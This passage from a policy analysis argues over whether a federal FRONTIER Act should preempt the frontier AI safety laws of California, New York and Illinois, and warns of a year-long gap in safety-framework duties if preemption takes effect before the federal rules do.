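This argument is weak for the three frontier laws. They are nearly identical, and Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply in California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit. A company can meet all three incident deadlines by always following the shortest. Most state AI bills concern other subjects, such as chatbots and hiring, and a federal law that overrode only frontier safety rules would not affect them.

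But the laws could diverge later. New York's regulator can add requirements, and other states have considered different thresholds. Letting a few states set the rules also raises a democratic objection. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Developers are unlikely to build separate models for these states, so their rules will affect people elsewhere, who cannot vote for the legislators who write them.

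The best argument for keeping state laws is that states have acted while Congress has not. When he signed SB 315, Pritzker said that many federal politicians were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. After the summer's breaches, Newsom and Hochul began looking for ways to strengthen their laws. State officials can also enforce the law when a president would prefer not to. The FRONTIER Act would preserve some of this by giving state attorneys general a role, but they could enforce only the duties Congress had written.

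States can also give in to lobbying, as New York did when it gave up its audits and release ban. The FRONTIER Act's duties are also mostly stricter than those in current state laws. If the act worked as written, the main loss from preemption would be the states' power to pass stronger laws later. That power is valuable because legislators can't foresee every problem. When they wrote SB 53, they did not expect its definition of an incident to look inadequate within a year.

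The state laws already contain a way to reduce duplication without preemption. California and New York can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state one if it is at least as strict. Illinois goes further and can accept federal compliance in place of its whole law if the federal rules include equivalent audits. In California and Illinois, breaking the chosen federal rule would also violate state law, so state officials could still enforce it. If Congress later weakened the rule, the state requirement could return. Developers would still need each state to accept the federal rule, but that burden seems small compared with the benefit of keeping a fallback.

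### A year without either set of rules

Khan's warning about a gap between state and federal rules applies to the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed the July version on 1 March 2027 and preemption began that day, the state duties to publish and follow a safety framework would end, but the federal ones would not start until March 2028. Illinois's audits, due to begin in January 2028, would never happen, and the largest developers would not need an independent verification organization until at least late August 2028.

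During that year, a developer could drop its framework without breaking American frontier law. It would still have duties in Europe if it sold its models there, and probably a reputation to protect. But if it released a new model every few months, several could come out before the federal rules began.

Congress could prevent this by ending each state duty only when the federal duty that replaces it takes effect. If the new federal office missed its deadlines, state law would remain in force for longer. Developers that wanted a single national standard would then have a good reason to lobby Congress to fund the office.
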